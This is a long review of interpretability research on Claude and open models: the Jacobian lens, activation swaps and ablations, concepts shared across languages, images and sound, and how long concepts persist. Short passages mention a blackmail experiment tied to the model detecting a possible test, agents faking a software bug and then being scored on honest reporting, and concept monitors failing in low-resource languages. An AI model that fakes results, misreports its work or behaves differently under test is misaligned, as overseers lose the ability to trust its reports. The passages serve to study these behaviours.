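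Work by Ostrow and colleagues gives some support to the second explanation, a mismatch with the J-lens vectors. Their theory is that the lens favours directions with consistent effects. They tested it on a small transformer trained to predict the output of a hidden Markov model, a random process whose underlying state is never directly visible. When they changed the task to make a direction's effects more or less consistent, the lens's response changed as predicted. The effect of "three" varies widely between counting, adding and squaring, so the lens could easily miss the direction the model uses for it, although Ostrow and colleagues did not test number words.

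Doubling the strength of the swap raised the total from 76 to 101 successes. In many of the failures at ordinary strength, the model kept its original answer but ranked the new one further down, which suggests that the swap was too weak. But the stronger swap is less natural. If "France" has strength 3 and "China" has strength 0, an ordinary swap gives 0 and 3, while a doubled one gives −3 and 6. "China" is then twice as strong as "France" ever was, and "France" has a negative strength, which the J-space does not allow. The 76 successes at ordinary strength are therefore better evidence of how the model normally works.

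The model's weights help explain how one direction can be used to answer many questions. For each neuron in the MLP blocks, the researchers looked for the closest match among J-lens vectors and an equal number of directions taken from neighbouring neurons. The closest match was a J-lens vector for about 15% of neurons before the workspace layers and 60–65% within them, so J-lens directions are unusually well connected to the rest of the network. Not every connected neuron necessarily uses the concept, so the swaps are still needed to test whether the model does.

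### The small part of a concept that matters most

A J-lens vector covers only part of the model's representation of a concept. The probes Gurnee and colleagues built for unspoken intermediates let researchers compare the J-space part with the rest.

For a probe of length 1 with 12% of its variance in the J-space, a typical share, the J-space part has length √0.12, or about 0.35, and the remainder has length √0.88, or about 0.94. If only size counted, we would expect the remainder to matter more.

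Yet swapping the J-space parts changed the answer 61% of the time, while swapping the remainders changed it only 28% of the time. The remainder swaps might work because the model reasons directly with the remainder, or because later layers reconstruct the concept from it and write the concept back into the J-space.

Holding the original concept's J-space strengths fixed, which blocks the second route, reduced the success rate to 6%. In a similar experiment where the model had to name something it was thinking of, blocking re-entry eliminated the remainder's effect.

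The 6% figure probably understates the remainder's importance. Holding the strengths fixed keeps the original concept active in the J-space while the remainder points to a different one. The J-space part nearly always prevails when the two conflict, but the remainder may still contribute when they agree, as they normally do.

### Avoiding a word

One objection to the blackmail experiment was that removing a concept's direction may only stop the model from saying certain words. In another experiment, removing a concept's direction made the model more likely to say the word for that concept.

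Gurnee and colleagues used 63 descriptions that imply something without naming it. One mentions croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, which imply France. In one task, the model had to name the country described. In a second task, it had to name a different country. Ablating "France" in the late workspace layers made the model less likely to say "France" in both tasks. Ablating it in the early workspace layers, from depth 38 to 54, hardly affected the first task, but in the second the model wrongly named the implied concept about five times as often. Ablating an unrelated concept of the same kind had a much smaller effect.

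To avoid saying "France", the model has to represent France as the country to avoid. The concept seems to serve this purpose in the early layers, while in the late layers it mostly prepares the word for output. The same J-lens word can have different functions at different depths, and an ablation across all workspace layers mixes their effects. The blackmail ablation covered all of these layers, so repeating it in the early ones alone might help separate the model's detection of a possible test from its ability to write about one.

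Some evidence suggests that concepts of this kind also influence behaviour beyond single-word answers. The researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to write about ethical principles if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. They then tested it without interruption on 27 transcripts in which an agent had faked a software bug, and asked for a progress report. On a scale from 0 (open admission) to 1 (presenting the fake as real), the average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 after training. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" also became more common in the lens. Ablating 176 such words raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the untrained model's at 0.25, so the ablation did not make models less honest in general. It may still have made an honest admission harder to write, since words like "truth" were probably on the list.

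### A Spanish passage and the width of a line

A model can represent a concept without using it for the task at hand. In the experiment with the Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the language and author that Sonnet 4.5 named, its word for "hello" (from "Hola" to "Bonjour") and the old currency it gave for the country (from the peseta to the franc), but not how it continued the text. Over the eight passages Gurnee and colleagues tested, such answers followed the swap almost every time.

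The researchers conclude that continuing a text is automatic and doesn't depend on the J-space. Their method weakens this conclusion a little, because they made the swap across the tokens of the question. If the passage kept its original activations, the model could still have picked up Spanish from there when it wrote the continuation. The tasks do differ, since the same swap changed the other answers. Swapping across the passage as well would show whether the continuation is independent of "Spanish" in the J-space.

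The experiment on line width approaches the question from the other side. The model saw text broken into lines of about equal length and had one of three tasks. For one passage, the results were:

| Task | Numbers in the lens | Original answer | After swapping the forties for the sixties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | None | Breaks lines at about the right column | No change |
| Give the line length | At 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
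| Give the first letter of the line length | At more than 20 positions | F | S |

The last row is the most informative because the model never writes a number in this task but needs "forty-six" to answer F. After the swap, it answered S, the first letter of every number in the sixties. The pattern held across eleven passages.

The unchanged line breaks are weaker evidence than they seem, because the lens showed no numbers during that task and the swap had little to exchange. But the model must still track the width in some other form, and it could act on a bug or a suspicious search result in the same way, while the lens shows nothing about it.

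### Removing the J-space

Swaps test one concept at a time. To see which tasks depend on the J-space as a whole, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each token. They kept the vectors for the unmodified model's ten most probable next words, so that the ablation would not simply delete the answer. They ran the ablation at three strengths, each covering a different range of layers.

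Sonnet 4.5 normally scored close to 100% on the two-step questions, but its accuracy dropped to nearly zero under the heaviest ablation. The ablation had much less effect on next-token predictions in ordinary text. When a prediction did change, the model had often lost a fact it needed to infer from the context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name, and wrote something plausible but generic instead.

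The researchers then tested the ablated model on fourteen tasks. Even heavy ablation had almost no effect on judging sentiment or grammar, picking the odd one out, answering multiple-choice questions or finding an answer in a passage. But the ablated model did much worse than the unmodified Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, on analogies, translation, summaries, sonnets, trivia questions and decoding a simple cipher. Ablation hurt performance on mathematics problems much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to keep the numbers it had written down in its activations.

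Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a division between automatic and flexible processing. The results fit about as well with a division between tasks where the answer was usually a label, one of several options or a piece of the text, and tasks where the model had to come up with the words itself. Trivia and multiple-choice questions both test knowledge, but the model got worse only at trivia. The ablation also protected only the words likely to come next, so in a sonnet or a translation it could have deleted words that the model planned to use a little later.

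The two-step questions are less open to this objection, because their answers come immediately and the exception should protect them. They are therefore better evidence than the sonnets are that multi-step reasoning depends on the J-space. The researchers cannot yet predict which tasks will need it.

### Hidden steps in open models

Outside groups have repeated some of these swaps on models with public weights. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports a success rate of 42% on the 192 swaps in a Qwen model, against 40% in the original experiment. On two-step questions, the rate was 52%, slightly below the 54–70% for the Claude models. Such similar rates in another company's model make it unlikely that the results depend on something peculiar to Claude.

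The same study tested two looped models, which run text through the same layers several times. They reached only 29% and 6% on the two-step swaps. Their base rates on these questions were also lower than Qwen's (48% and 28%, compared with 63%), so the swap may not explain all of the drop. One of them did nearly as well as Qwen on the 192 swaps, at 38%, so the two tests evidently measure somewhat different abilities.

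*MicroLens* (2026) examines Gemma-3-4B-it, a small Google model with 34 layers, on the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". At the token "Dallas", the J-lens ranks the state among its top five words from about layer 7, while the logit lens does so only from layer 22. Replacing "Texas" with "California" at that token makes the model answer "Sacramento".

The state is also readable at the last token of the prompt, and it appears before the capital, as we would expect if the model takes two steps. But the same swap fails there, and the model names a state instead of its capital. At that position, the "California" direction seems mostly to push the model towards saying "California". The lens output alone doesn't distinguish the two positions. The Claude experiments usually swapped at every token, so their success rates don't show which positions mattered.

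### Activations that never occur in normal use

Every swap creates an activation the model would probably never produce by itself. After the researchers replace "spider" with "ant", the rest of the activation still comes from a sentence about an animal that spins webs. The later layers were not trained on this combination, so their response might not show how they handle ordinary input.

This is a bigger problem for ablations than for swaps. A damaged model may well become unable to answer two-step questions, so the drop to nearly zero needs to be compared with the effect of equally large damage elsewhere. Gurnee and colleagues included a control that removed random directions at the medium strength. But damage is a poor explanation for successful swaps, because a damaged model would be unlikely to give exactly 6 legs, 133 or the yuan.

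A successful swap shows that the later layers can use the new concept, but not how much they relied on the original one. The swap could work through a connection that the model rarely uses. The arithmetic example is more convincing on this point, because each number had its effect at the same depth where it appeared in the unmodified model.

Copying a complete activation from another prompt avoids part of the problem, since the model produced that activation itself. In Gemma, this worked at the last token, at least in the later layers, where swapping the names of the states had failed. But a copied activation contains everything the model had computed at that point, possibly including the capital, so the result doesn't show that the state was the part that mattered.

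## The same concept in different languages, images and sound

When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Chinese for the antonym of 小 ("small"), it answered 大 ("big"). In the middle layers, the J-lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, replacing these two words with "long" and "longer" changed the answer to 长 ("long").

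The swap used directions for English words, but the model answered with the matching Chinese character. If the swap had only made the word "long" more likely, the answer would have been in English. The later layers must have taken the meaning from the changed direction and the language from somewhere else.

The English readings may still come from the lens rather than the model. The J-lens averages over texts that resemble the training data, which are probably mostly English. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a concept of largeness raises the score of "big" by 2 in English texts and 0.2 in Chinese ones, and the score of 大 by 0.2 in English texts and 2 in Chinese ones. If nine texts in ten are English, the average is 1.82 for "big" and 0.38 for 大. The lens would then show "big" in a Chinese conversation, even though the concept is not specific to either language. Researchers could test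 this by computing the lens from Chinese texts alone.

### One task in three languages

Anthropic had studied the same task a year earlier in Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, the company's short account, reports that the same core features were active when the model was asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. These features came from a transcoder, a network that imitates a model's MLP blocks. Each transcoder feature reads from one direction and writes to another.

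The researchers changed the three parts of the task separately. When they replaced the features for antonyms with features for synonyms, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. When they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", it gave an antonym of "hot", again in the prompt's language. Replacing the features that identify the language changed only the language of the answer.

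The features for "synonym" and "hot" came from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese, which is good evidence of shared concepts. However, the synonym features needed about six times their normal strength. The sharing was also incomplete. Of 27 features in the shared part of the circuit, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 had enough influence to appear in all three attribution graphs. The features for "large" also had stronger direct effects on English words than on French or Chinese ones.

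To see how common sharing is, the researchers compared the sets of features, A and B, that were active anywhere in a paragraph and in its translation:

overlap = (number of features in both A and B) / (number of features in A or B)

If two translations of a paragraph each activate 100 features and share 40, they activate 160 different features in total, so the overlap is 40/160, or 0.25. Translations overlapped more than unrelated paragraphs did, mainly in the middle layers. The overlap was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different writing systems.

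In September 2025, Anthropic noticed that the overlap increases with the length of the text. This could be because longer texts contain more accidental activations, so the researchers compared single sentences from English and French versions of the same paragraphs. The last sentences overlapped more than the first, although they were not longer on average. In unrelated paragraphs, the first sentences overlapped more. Accidental activations should have affected first and last sentences equally, so the increase probably reflects what the model has understood by the end of a paragraph.

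A model that shares concepts across languages needs a way to express them in a particular language. Gurnee and colleagues found features that seem to do this by applying the J-lens to the directions each transcoder feature reads from and writes to. One feature reads "water", "água", "eau" and other words for water, along with common French words such as "avec" and "dans". It writes "eau" and fragments that begin with "ea". A second feature combines love with French and writes "am", the start of "amour". A third combines games with French and writes "j", the start of "jeu", in Latin, Cyrillic, Japanese, Devanagari and Arabic script.

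These features fit the antonym experiments well because they take the concept and the language as separate inputs. But they are three selected examples, and the researchers interpreted them from the model's weights without testing how removing one affects a translation.

### The Golden Gate Bridge and what counts as transfer

The best-known example of a concept that crosses from text to images dates from 2024, when *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the study that found the code-error feature, also described a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature was active on mentions of the bridge in several languages and on photographs of it. Turning the feature up made the model claim to be the bridge. Anthropic let the public talk to this version, which Willison (2025) calls "the delightful Golden Gate Claude".

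The researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text, so it could not have learned to link the picture of a bridge with its name from captioned photographs. The language model itself must therefore represent both in a similar way.

The steering, however, took place in written conversation. A full test would be to turn up the feature while giving the model a photograph of another bridge and asking which city the bridge is in. If the model answered "San Francisco", the direction found in text would also have changed how the model interpreted a picture.

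A direction found in one medium or language therefore transfers to another only if it detects the concept there without refitting, and if changing it there changes an answer that depends on the concept. The answer should preferably not contain the concept's name. The eye and smile features from the smiley-face experiments come close to this standard, but those drawings were made of text.

### The semantic hub

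In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for both kinds of evidence in languages, arithmetic, code, images and sound. The name comes from a theory in neuroscience that a central hub in the brain combines information from "spokes" such as vision and hearing. They hypothesized that a model's middle layers similarly place inputs with the same meaning close together, whatever their form.

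The first test measures the cosine similarity between two activations, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. The researchers subtracted the similarity of unrelated inputs:

gain = similarity of matching pairs − similarity of unrelated pairs

The experiment used 5,260 English sentences with Chinese translations and four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Llama-2 and Llama-3 were trained mostly on English, Baichuan-2 mostly on Chinese, and BLOOM on a more balanced mixture. The raw similarity exceeded 0.8 in some middle layers, but the gain peaked at around 0.25, so most of the raw score is unrelated to the meaning of the sentences. The gain was concentrated in the middle layers, and it appeared in BLOOM too.

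The gain was only a few hundredths for images and sounds. The researchers compared 1,000 photographs with their captions in two vision-language models, LLaVA and Chameleon. They also compared 1,000 ten-second recordings with labels such as "duck quacking" in SALMONN, a model that accepts audio. We should expect a smaller gain here because a caption mentions only part of what a photograph shows, but a gain this small is still weak evidence of a shared format by itself.

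#### Reading the shared space

The second test used the logit lens to look for words in the models' activations. When Llama-3 read Chinese text, the English translation of the next word scored higher than the Chinese word from about layer 17 to layer 31. Baichuan-2 showed the opposite pattern, with Chinese words appearing in its middle layers when it read English. BLOOM had no clear intermediate language, and its closest tokens were mostly symbols without an obvious meaning. BLOOM still had similar activations for translations, so a model can have a space shared across languages that doesn't match the words of any one language.

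Arithmetic expressions gave similar results, with Llama-3's activations often closest to English words that matched the expression. For code, the researchers first looked at 6,923 commas in Python lists. In Llama-2's middle layers, "and" scored higher than the token that came next, as if the model were continuing an English list. But "and" often follows a comma in ordinary prose, and the comparison words, "or" and "not", are less common, which makes the result less impressive.

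A test with function arguments is more convincing. In Python, "range(start, end)" produces a series of numbers, and a programmer replaces "start" and "end" with values, as in "range(0, 10)". The test covered 540 arguments in various functions. Just before each argument, the representations in the early and middle layers were usually closer to its role, such as "start", than to the expression that followed, even though the word for the role rarely appeared in the program.

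The researchers gave LLaVA plain red, green, blue or black pictures. In the middle layers, the colour's name was the top word at up to about 20% of image positions. In photographs, the object at a position also scored well above a random object. In Chameleon, this held in only one layer, and the difference was not statistically significant. One possible reason is that Chameleon learned to predict pieces of images as well as words, so its training did little to make it prepare a word at an image position. In SALMONN, the lens readings for a sound matched that sound's label better than other labels.

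Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the J-space consists of words because their models can produce only words. They think a model that also generates images might develop a visual part, which a lens that lists words would miss.

#### Changing the answer

Wu and colleagues steered Llama-3 with the difference between the English words "Good" and "Bad" while it continued Spanish and Chinese texts. They compared this with steering that used the equivalent words in the language of the text. The table shows the change in the average sentiment score.

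| Text | Intended change | Words in the same language | English words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | More positive | +0.032 | +0.016 |
| Spanish | More negative | −0.018 | −0.004 |
| Chinese | More positive | −0.025 | +0.001 |
| Chinese | More negative | −0.026 | −0.017 |

All four changes produced by steering with English words were in the intended direction, but they were smaller than the variation between repeated runs (standard deviations of 0.022 to 0.040). This is weak support for Wu and colleagues' claim that steering across languages is consistently successful. The antonym experiments are much better evidence that models share concepts across languages.

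The results for code are stronger. The researchers took 159 cases in which Llama-2 would write "range" with only an end value, and added the difference between the directions for "start" and "end" at the opening bracket. The model then wrote the equivalent call with a starting value of 0 in up to 67% of cases. The word "start" never appeared in the output, so the steering must have affected which arguments the model wrote.

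In an image test, researchers showed Chameleon two colours and replaced the activations for one of them with a direction for the name of a third colour. They counted a trial as successful only if the model named both the new colour and the untouched one. This rules out a general push towards the new word, which would have affected both answers. The best success rate was over 80%, in a set of 48 trials.

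This shows that Chameleon can use a word at a position that normally holds part of an image. But the researchers overwrote the image's activations completely, so the result doesn't show that images normally produce the same direction, and Chameleon's weak readings are a reason to doubt that they do. The swap of "dog" for "cat" in LLaVA is better evidence of a shared direction, because details of the photograph, such as the Dalmatian's spots, survived the change.

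For sounds, the researchers played animal recordings to SALMONN and asked whether the animal was a mammal. They subtracted the direction for the animal's name and added the direction for a different animal's name, replacing a mammal with a non-mammal or the reverse. The answer shifted as intended in both cases. A push to say the new animal's name would not explain this shift, because the answers were "Yes" and "No". But the effect was small, and the average probability of "mammal" stayed above one half even when the researchers steered mammals towards non-mammals.

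The code and sound experiments come closest to real transfer, because directions taken from words changed answers that didn't contain those words. The effects in the sound experiments were small and came from a single model.

### Shared concepts or English?

Researchers disagree about what the English words in the middle layers mean. *LinguaMap* (2026) summarizes several studies finding that models such as Llama-2 process other languages through internal English representations, even when neither the question nor the answer is in English. By contrast, *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) describes a representation shared by all languages, which later layers convert into a specific language. The usual measurements may also exaggerate how much the languages share, how much the models rely on English, or both.

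*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compares several ways to identify a model's internal language from the same activations, across up to 12 models and 27 languages. One method uses the logit lens or the tuned lens to generate a short continuation from a middle layer, then identifies the continuation's language. Another fits a bell-shaped distribution to each language's activations and calculates which distribution a new activation most likely belongs to.

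The logit lens showed the most English. On the same prompts, the clouds assigned more probability to the task's language, especially between the middle and the third quarter of the layers. In Llama-3.1, for example, the logit lens still showed a lot of English in layers where the clouds already favoured the task's language. The tuned lens also favoured the task's language, but it may just have skipped ahead to the output.

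Both kinds of method can be right about the same activation. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the first is near 3 for French text and near −3 for English text. The output matrix has the row (0, 1) for "dog" and (0.1, 0.5) for "chien". For the activation (3, 2), "dog" scores 2 and "chien" scores 0.3 + 1 = 1.3. The activation is grouped with those for French text, but the lens returns an English word. The question of which language the model is "thinking" in has no single answer here, because the first number identifies the language of the text and the second carries most of the meaning.

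Bayazit and colleagues also found less English in the middle layers of models with better multilingual abilities. When the models translated between two languages other than English, English words remained prominent in Llama-2, less so in Aya-23, and least in Apertus-8B. The amount of English in the middle layers therefore depends on the model as well as the measurement.

#### Separating the language from the content

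Copying activations from one prompt to another avoids having to choose a lens. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) looked for passages that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another. One pair of directions was Hindi to English and Kashmiri to English. Kashmiri has far less text online than Hindi. The researchers copied the activation at the last token of the successful prompt into the failing prompt, one layer at a time. As controls, they used activations from a different passage and the average activation over many passages.

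The controls matter because copying from a successful prompt might supply only a general instruction, such as "write good English". In Gemma 3 4B, copying at layer 17 of 34 raised the translation score by 1.79 points when the activation came from the same passage and lowered it by 2.35 when it came from a different one. These figures combine seven pairs of directions that share a target language. The activation at that layer therefore contains information about the particular passage that the model can use even when the original text was in another language.

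The effect was larger on a reading test. When the researchers copied an activation from a question the model had answered correctly in one language, the model's accuracy on the same question in another language rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17. When the activation came from a different question, accuracy stayed near the 25% expected by chance. But the questions were multiple-choice, so the copied activation may have contained only the letter of the answer. The translation result is therefore better evidence of shared content.

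The output language changed separately from the content. When the successful prompt asked for English and the failing one asked for another language, copying activations at layers 15 and 16 switched the output to English. Activations from a different passage worked equally well, so the signal for English does not depend on the content. Other output languages were settled only around layer 24. Qian and Scherrer conclude that a default signal for English appears first, then the content, and finally the output language. They found the same order in a Qwen and a Llama model.

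The early switch alone would not show that English is a default, because the copied prompts had asked for English. The argument depends on the other languages becoming settled later. If English is a default, that explains how it can dominate the middle layers even though the content is not in English. Both signals are present, and a lens that reads words combines them.

There is less agreement about whether the model settles the language or the concept first. According to *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026), a 2025 study that also copied activations found that the two can change independently, but that the language is settled earlier. The word "Chinese" in the antonym reading doesn't resolve this, because a language name in the lens doesn't necessarily control what the model writes, as the Spanish passages showed.

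#### When similarity scores hide sharing

Similarity scores can also underestimate how much two languages share. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) examines NLLB-200, a translation model from Meta that covers 200 languages. Its activations roughly follow a simple sum:

activation ≈ concept + language

Suppose "water" adds (1, 0) to an activation, "fire" adds (0, 1), English adds (5, 0) and Chinese adds (0, 5). The English and Chinese activations for "water" are then (6, 0) and (1, 5). English "water" is much closer to English "fire", at (5, 1), than to Chinese "water". After we subtract what each language adds, both activations for "water" are (1, 0).

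In NLLB-200, subtracting each language's average raised a measure of how well concepts separate from one another from 1.15 to 2.46. Random labels give 1.01. The improvement was slightly larger for languages with different scripts. These numbers come from isolated words, which give the model little information beyond the language, so the correction may matter less in full sentences.

*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) reports that language identity is only approximately separable, with overlaps that follow the relationships between languages. The study doesn't cover low-resource languages (those with little training text) or languages outside the Indo-European family.

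### Languages with little training text

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) examines models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers cut this reasoning short to test whether a model had already worked out the answer internally. On easier tasks, it often had in well-represented languages, but much less often in low-resource ones. On harder benchmarks, the effect mostly disappeared. The evidence so far is therefore less encouraging for low-resource languages, where sharing concepts should help most because a model could apply what it learned in English.

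The internal steps also became more similar to those for English, particularly in well-represented languages and on questions the model answered correctly. This is consistent with models working through English, but equally consistent with them using shared concepts that they have learned best in English.

The model may be failing to get from the words to the concept. In Qian and Scherrer's translations into English, the model wrote better English when it received an activation from a prompt in a language it understood better, so at least part of the problem was in understanding the source text. Reporting the Kashmiri results separately would show whether this explanation holds for languages with very little training text.

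A concept monitor built in English has the same problem. If the model doesn't recognize a dangerous dose in Kashmiri, its "danger" direction will stay inactive, even if that direction works well in French. Steering also needs its own checks in other languages. *From Stories to Features* (2026) tests steering in seven languages and scores both whether the output expresses the concept and whether it mixes languages. Without the language-mixing score, a direction that only inserts English words could appear to transfer.

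### Do different models converge?

Huh and colleagues made a more ambitious claim about separate models in 2024. They proposed that networks trained on different data, tasks and media converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow, which they called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. If they are right, a language model and an image model should increasingly represent the same things as similar. The two models could do so without sharing any directions, so this convergence is different from the transfer that Wu and colleagues tested within one model.

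The evidence depends on how researchers measure agreement between models. A global measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs in one model with those in another. A local measure checks whether each input has the same nearest neighbours in both. If five of the ten inputs closest to "dog" are the same in both models, the local score for "dog" is 0.5. With 1,000 inputs, the score expected by chance is about 0.01.

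Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, compared such scores with those for randomly paired inputs. As *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) explains, after this correction the global measures mostly stopped rising with model size, but the local measure still rose. Part of the apparent convergence may therefore come from larger models having more room for accidental correlations, a concern that *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also raises. This leaves a narrower claim, that models increasingly place the same things close to one another.

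*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) gives an even stronger reason to distrust raw CKA scores. Models with random weights had an average similarity of 0.864, compared with 0.612 after training. Networks that have learned nothing can't share a model of reality, so much of the similarity must come from their common architecture. Among trained models, similarity was highest on hard problems, where their reasoning failed, and in the layers that process the input. Two models that represent a question similarly may therefore still reason about it differently.

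Word lists also vary more across models than the relationships between concepts do. *From Stories to Features* compares the top 20 words for the same concept in different models. The average overlap is 0.028, well above the chance level of 0.001, but that is only about one shared word per pair of lists. Different word lists are therefore weak evidence that two models represent a concept differently.

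Comparing directions across models requires a map from one model's activations to the other's, and a flexible map could create the agreement it is supposed to measure. *Double Trouble* (2026) avoids this by fitting the map on 3,000 common English words and testing it on 1,000 other English concepts. The study compares models trained only on English with models that also learned a second language. It measures where each concept falls on 50 contrasts, such as red versus white. A wedding dress, for example, could fall closer to red or to white depending on the second language.

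In all 32 comparisons, the bilingual models differed more from the English-only models in where they placed the concepts than the English-only models differed from one another. The second language had changed the English concepts, which is good evidence that languages share representations inside a model. It is also a reason not to call those representations language-neutral.

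## How long a concept lasts, across layers and across text

Concepts keep a fairly stable format across the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but many fade along the text unless something renews them. The model can often retrieve them later when they are relevant.

### The middle band of layers

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses several measurements to place the boundaries of the workspace layers at about 38 and 92 on the scale from 0 to 100. For one of them, the researchers calculated how similar each layer's J-lens vectors for different words are to one another, then used centered kernel alignment to compare these similarities between pairs of layers. The layers formed three blocks: roughly the first third of the model, a long middle block and a short block at the end. If "spider" is close to "ant" and far from "France" in one middle layer,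 the same tends to hold in the other middle layers.

The readings change at the same boundaries. Their excess kurtosis is high when a few words stand out in a reading. It is near zero in the first third of the layers, rises at the start of the middle block and falls in the last few layers. The lens's top words almost never match the model's next token in the early layers. The match improves slowly through the middle layers and jumps near the end, where most readings become predictions of the output.

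The measured layers are about four points apart, so each boundary is uncertain by about that much, and the gaps make the transitions look sharper than they are. In some models the change is more gradual. A bigger problem is that all these measurements use the lens, which may fail in the early layers.

Gurnee and colleagues therefore ran an experiment that doesn't depend on the lens. Before the first layer, a model converts each token into a vector called its embedding. The researchers replaced the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of the embeddings for two countries, A and B:

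e = (1 − α) e_B + α e_A

The mixture appeared in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". There were 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, and α rose from 0 to 1. At every layer, the researchers measured how far the activation h had moved from the one for pure B towards the one for pure A:

share = (h − h_B) · (h_A − h_B) / ‖h_A − h_B‖²

For example, if h_B is (1, 2), h_A is (5, 2) and h is (2, 3), the share is (1 × 4 + 1 × 0) / 16 = 0.25, or a quarter of the way from B to A.

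In the early layers, the share followed the mixture, so an input with a little more of A gave an activation with a little more of A. From about layer 38, the share stayed close to 0 or 1 and switched abruptly between them. The model itself therefore seems to start processing its input differently at about this depth.

The band starts gradually, with the change beginning well before layer 38. If the share followed the mixture exactly, α would have to rise by 0.8 to take the share from 0.1 to 0.9. In Sonnet 4.5, the required rise shrank steeply between about layers 21 and 42. The experiment provides no evidence about the upper boundary at layer 92.

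The researchers then looked at single sentences with the most ambiguous mixtures. In the early layers, the shares clustered around one half. About halfway through the model, the J-space part of the activation had settled on one country in most trials, while the rest had often not settled on either. Global workspace theory predicts such an all-or-nothing change when information becomes conscious in humans. Dehaene and Naccache, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, had asked for a test of it. They mention the result but still do not consider such all-or-nothing entry fully demonstrated.

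Mixed embeddings never occur in ordinary text, and the experiment concerns the identity of a word in the prompt. It doesn't show that an assessment such as "this code has a bug" also forms around layer 38.

Studies using other methods agree that the middle layers are special, but not on their exact boundaries. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) compared layers on 32 text-embedding tasks, which use a model's activations as summaries of texts. Intermediate layers consistently gave better results than the last layer in several kinds of network. This suggests that the middle layers contain the most widely useful information about a text. The finding fits a band from 38 to 92, but it also fits a much narrower one.

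*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) studied directions for 171 emotions in Sonnet 4.5, found without the J-lens. The similarities between these directions stayed much the same from the early-middle layers to the late ones. For example, fear and anxiety have similar directions, while joy and sadness have opposed ones.

A stable arrangement lets many layers use the same format, but a particular concept may not stay active throughout the band. In the arithmetic example, 42 replaced 21 at the top of the list after only two of the measured layers. The layer studies are good evidence that the format persists across layers, but how long any particular concept lasts has to be measured separately.

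### Counting repeated words

Autocorrelation is the measure that Gurnee and colleagues used to compare the lens's top words at nearby tokens. Suppose the top words at eight successive tokens are:

face, face, face, face, tree, tree, tree, tree

Six of the seven neighbouring pairs match, or 86%. If we shuffle the words, any two positions match with probability 3/7, or 43%. Neighbours therefore match twice as often as by chance, which is ln 2, or about 0.69, on a logarithmic scale like the one the researchers used. None of the four pairs that are four tokens apart match, so repeating the calculation at different distances also shows how quickly the words change. If "face" and "tree" alternated instead, the shuffled rate would still be 43%, but no neighbours would match.

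The comparison with shuffled words removes matches that occur only because a layer's top word is common. A layer whose top word was always "the" would match 100% of the time, but it would also do so after shuffling. If the shuffling stays within one text, the comparison also removes matches from a concept that is active throughout that text. The measure counts a change from "face" to "faces" as the end of a concept. For both reasons, it may underestimate how long some concepts last.

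The J-lens favors steady effects, which biases the measure in the other direction. The high autocorrelation in the middle layers is therefore reasonable evidence that some concepts last for several tokens, but a poor estimate of how common such concepts are.

A single text can contain both lasting and changing concepts. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply", its output contained only the count. The lens showed words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness" near the top of the list until the final few layers. It also showed "halfway" and "done", which followed the model's progress through the count and appeared in neither the prompt nor the output.

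### Six unrelated words or one category

To find out how many concepts can be active at once, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model comma-separated lists of 80 words. At each comma, they counted a list word as present if it was among the lens's top 25 words in at least one workspace layer.

When the words in a list were unrelated, about six of the words the model had already read were present across its layers at any comma. This number stayed flat as the list grew because older words dropped out. Only one or two were present in the single layer at depth 79, so the model can keep more words available by holding different ones in different layers.

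These numbers are much smaller than the roughly 25 J-lens vectors active at a typical token. Dehaene and Naccache prefer the smaller figures, which they describe as one or two ideas per layer and about six in total, because many of the 25 vectors may describe aspects of the same object or scene. Most estimates put human working memory at three or four items. The comparison is rough, since a stricter cut-off than the top 25 would lower the model's count.

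Lists of related words gave a very different result. Once the model had read the first few animals in a list of 80, nearly all 80 were present, including those it had not read yet. The count could exceed 25 because it combined the top 25 from each of 14 workspace layers, 350 places in all.

These readings include words the model had not read, so they are not a record of the list. The model probably represents the category "animal", which the lens can only display as the names of many animals. The number of words is therefore a poor measure of how many ideas are active in the model.

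The category lasted until another one replaced it, so the arrival of new material mattered more than the number of tokens that had passed. When colours followed eight animals, colour words dominated the lens after a single colour. In lists of four 20-word blocks, each category appeared at the start of its block, stayed throughout and disappeared within the first few words of the next block. Individual words also stayed present long after the model had read them if the category didn't change.

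This is good evidence that a category can persist across tokens. But each new word in a block was another example of the category, so the text kept reintroducing the concept. A stricter test would follow the animal list with text unrelated to any category and measure how long the animal words remained.

### Thinking of citrus fruits while copying a sentence

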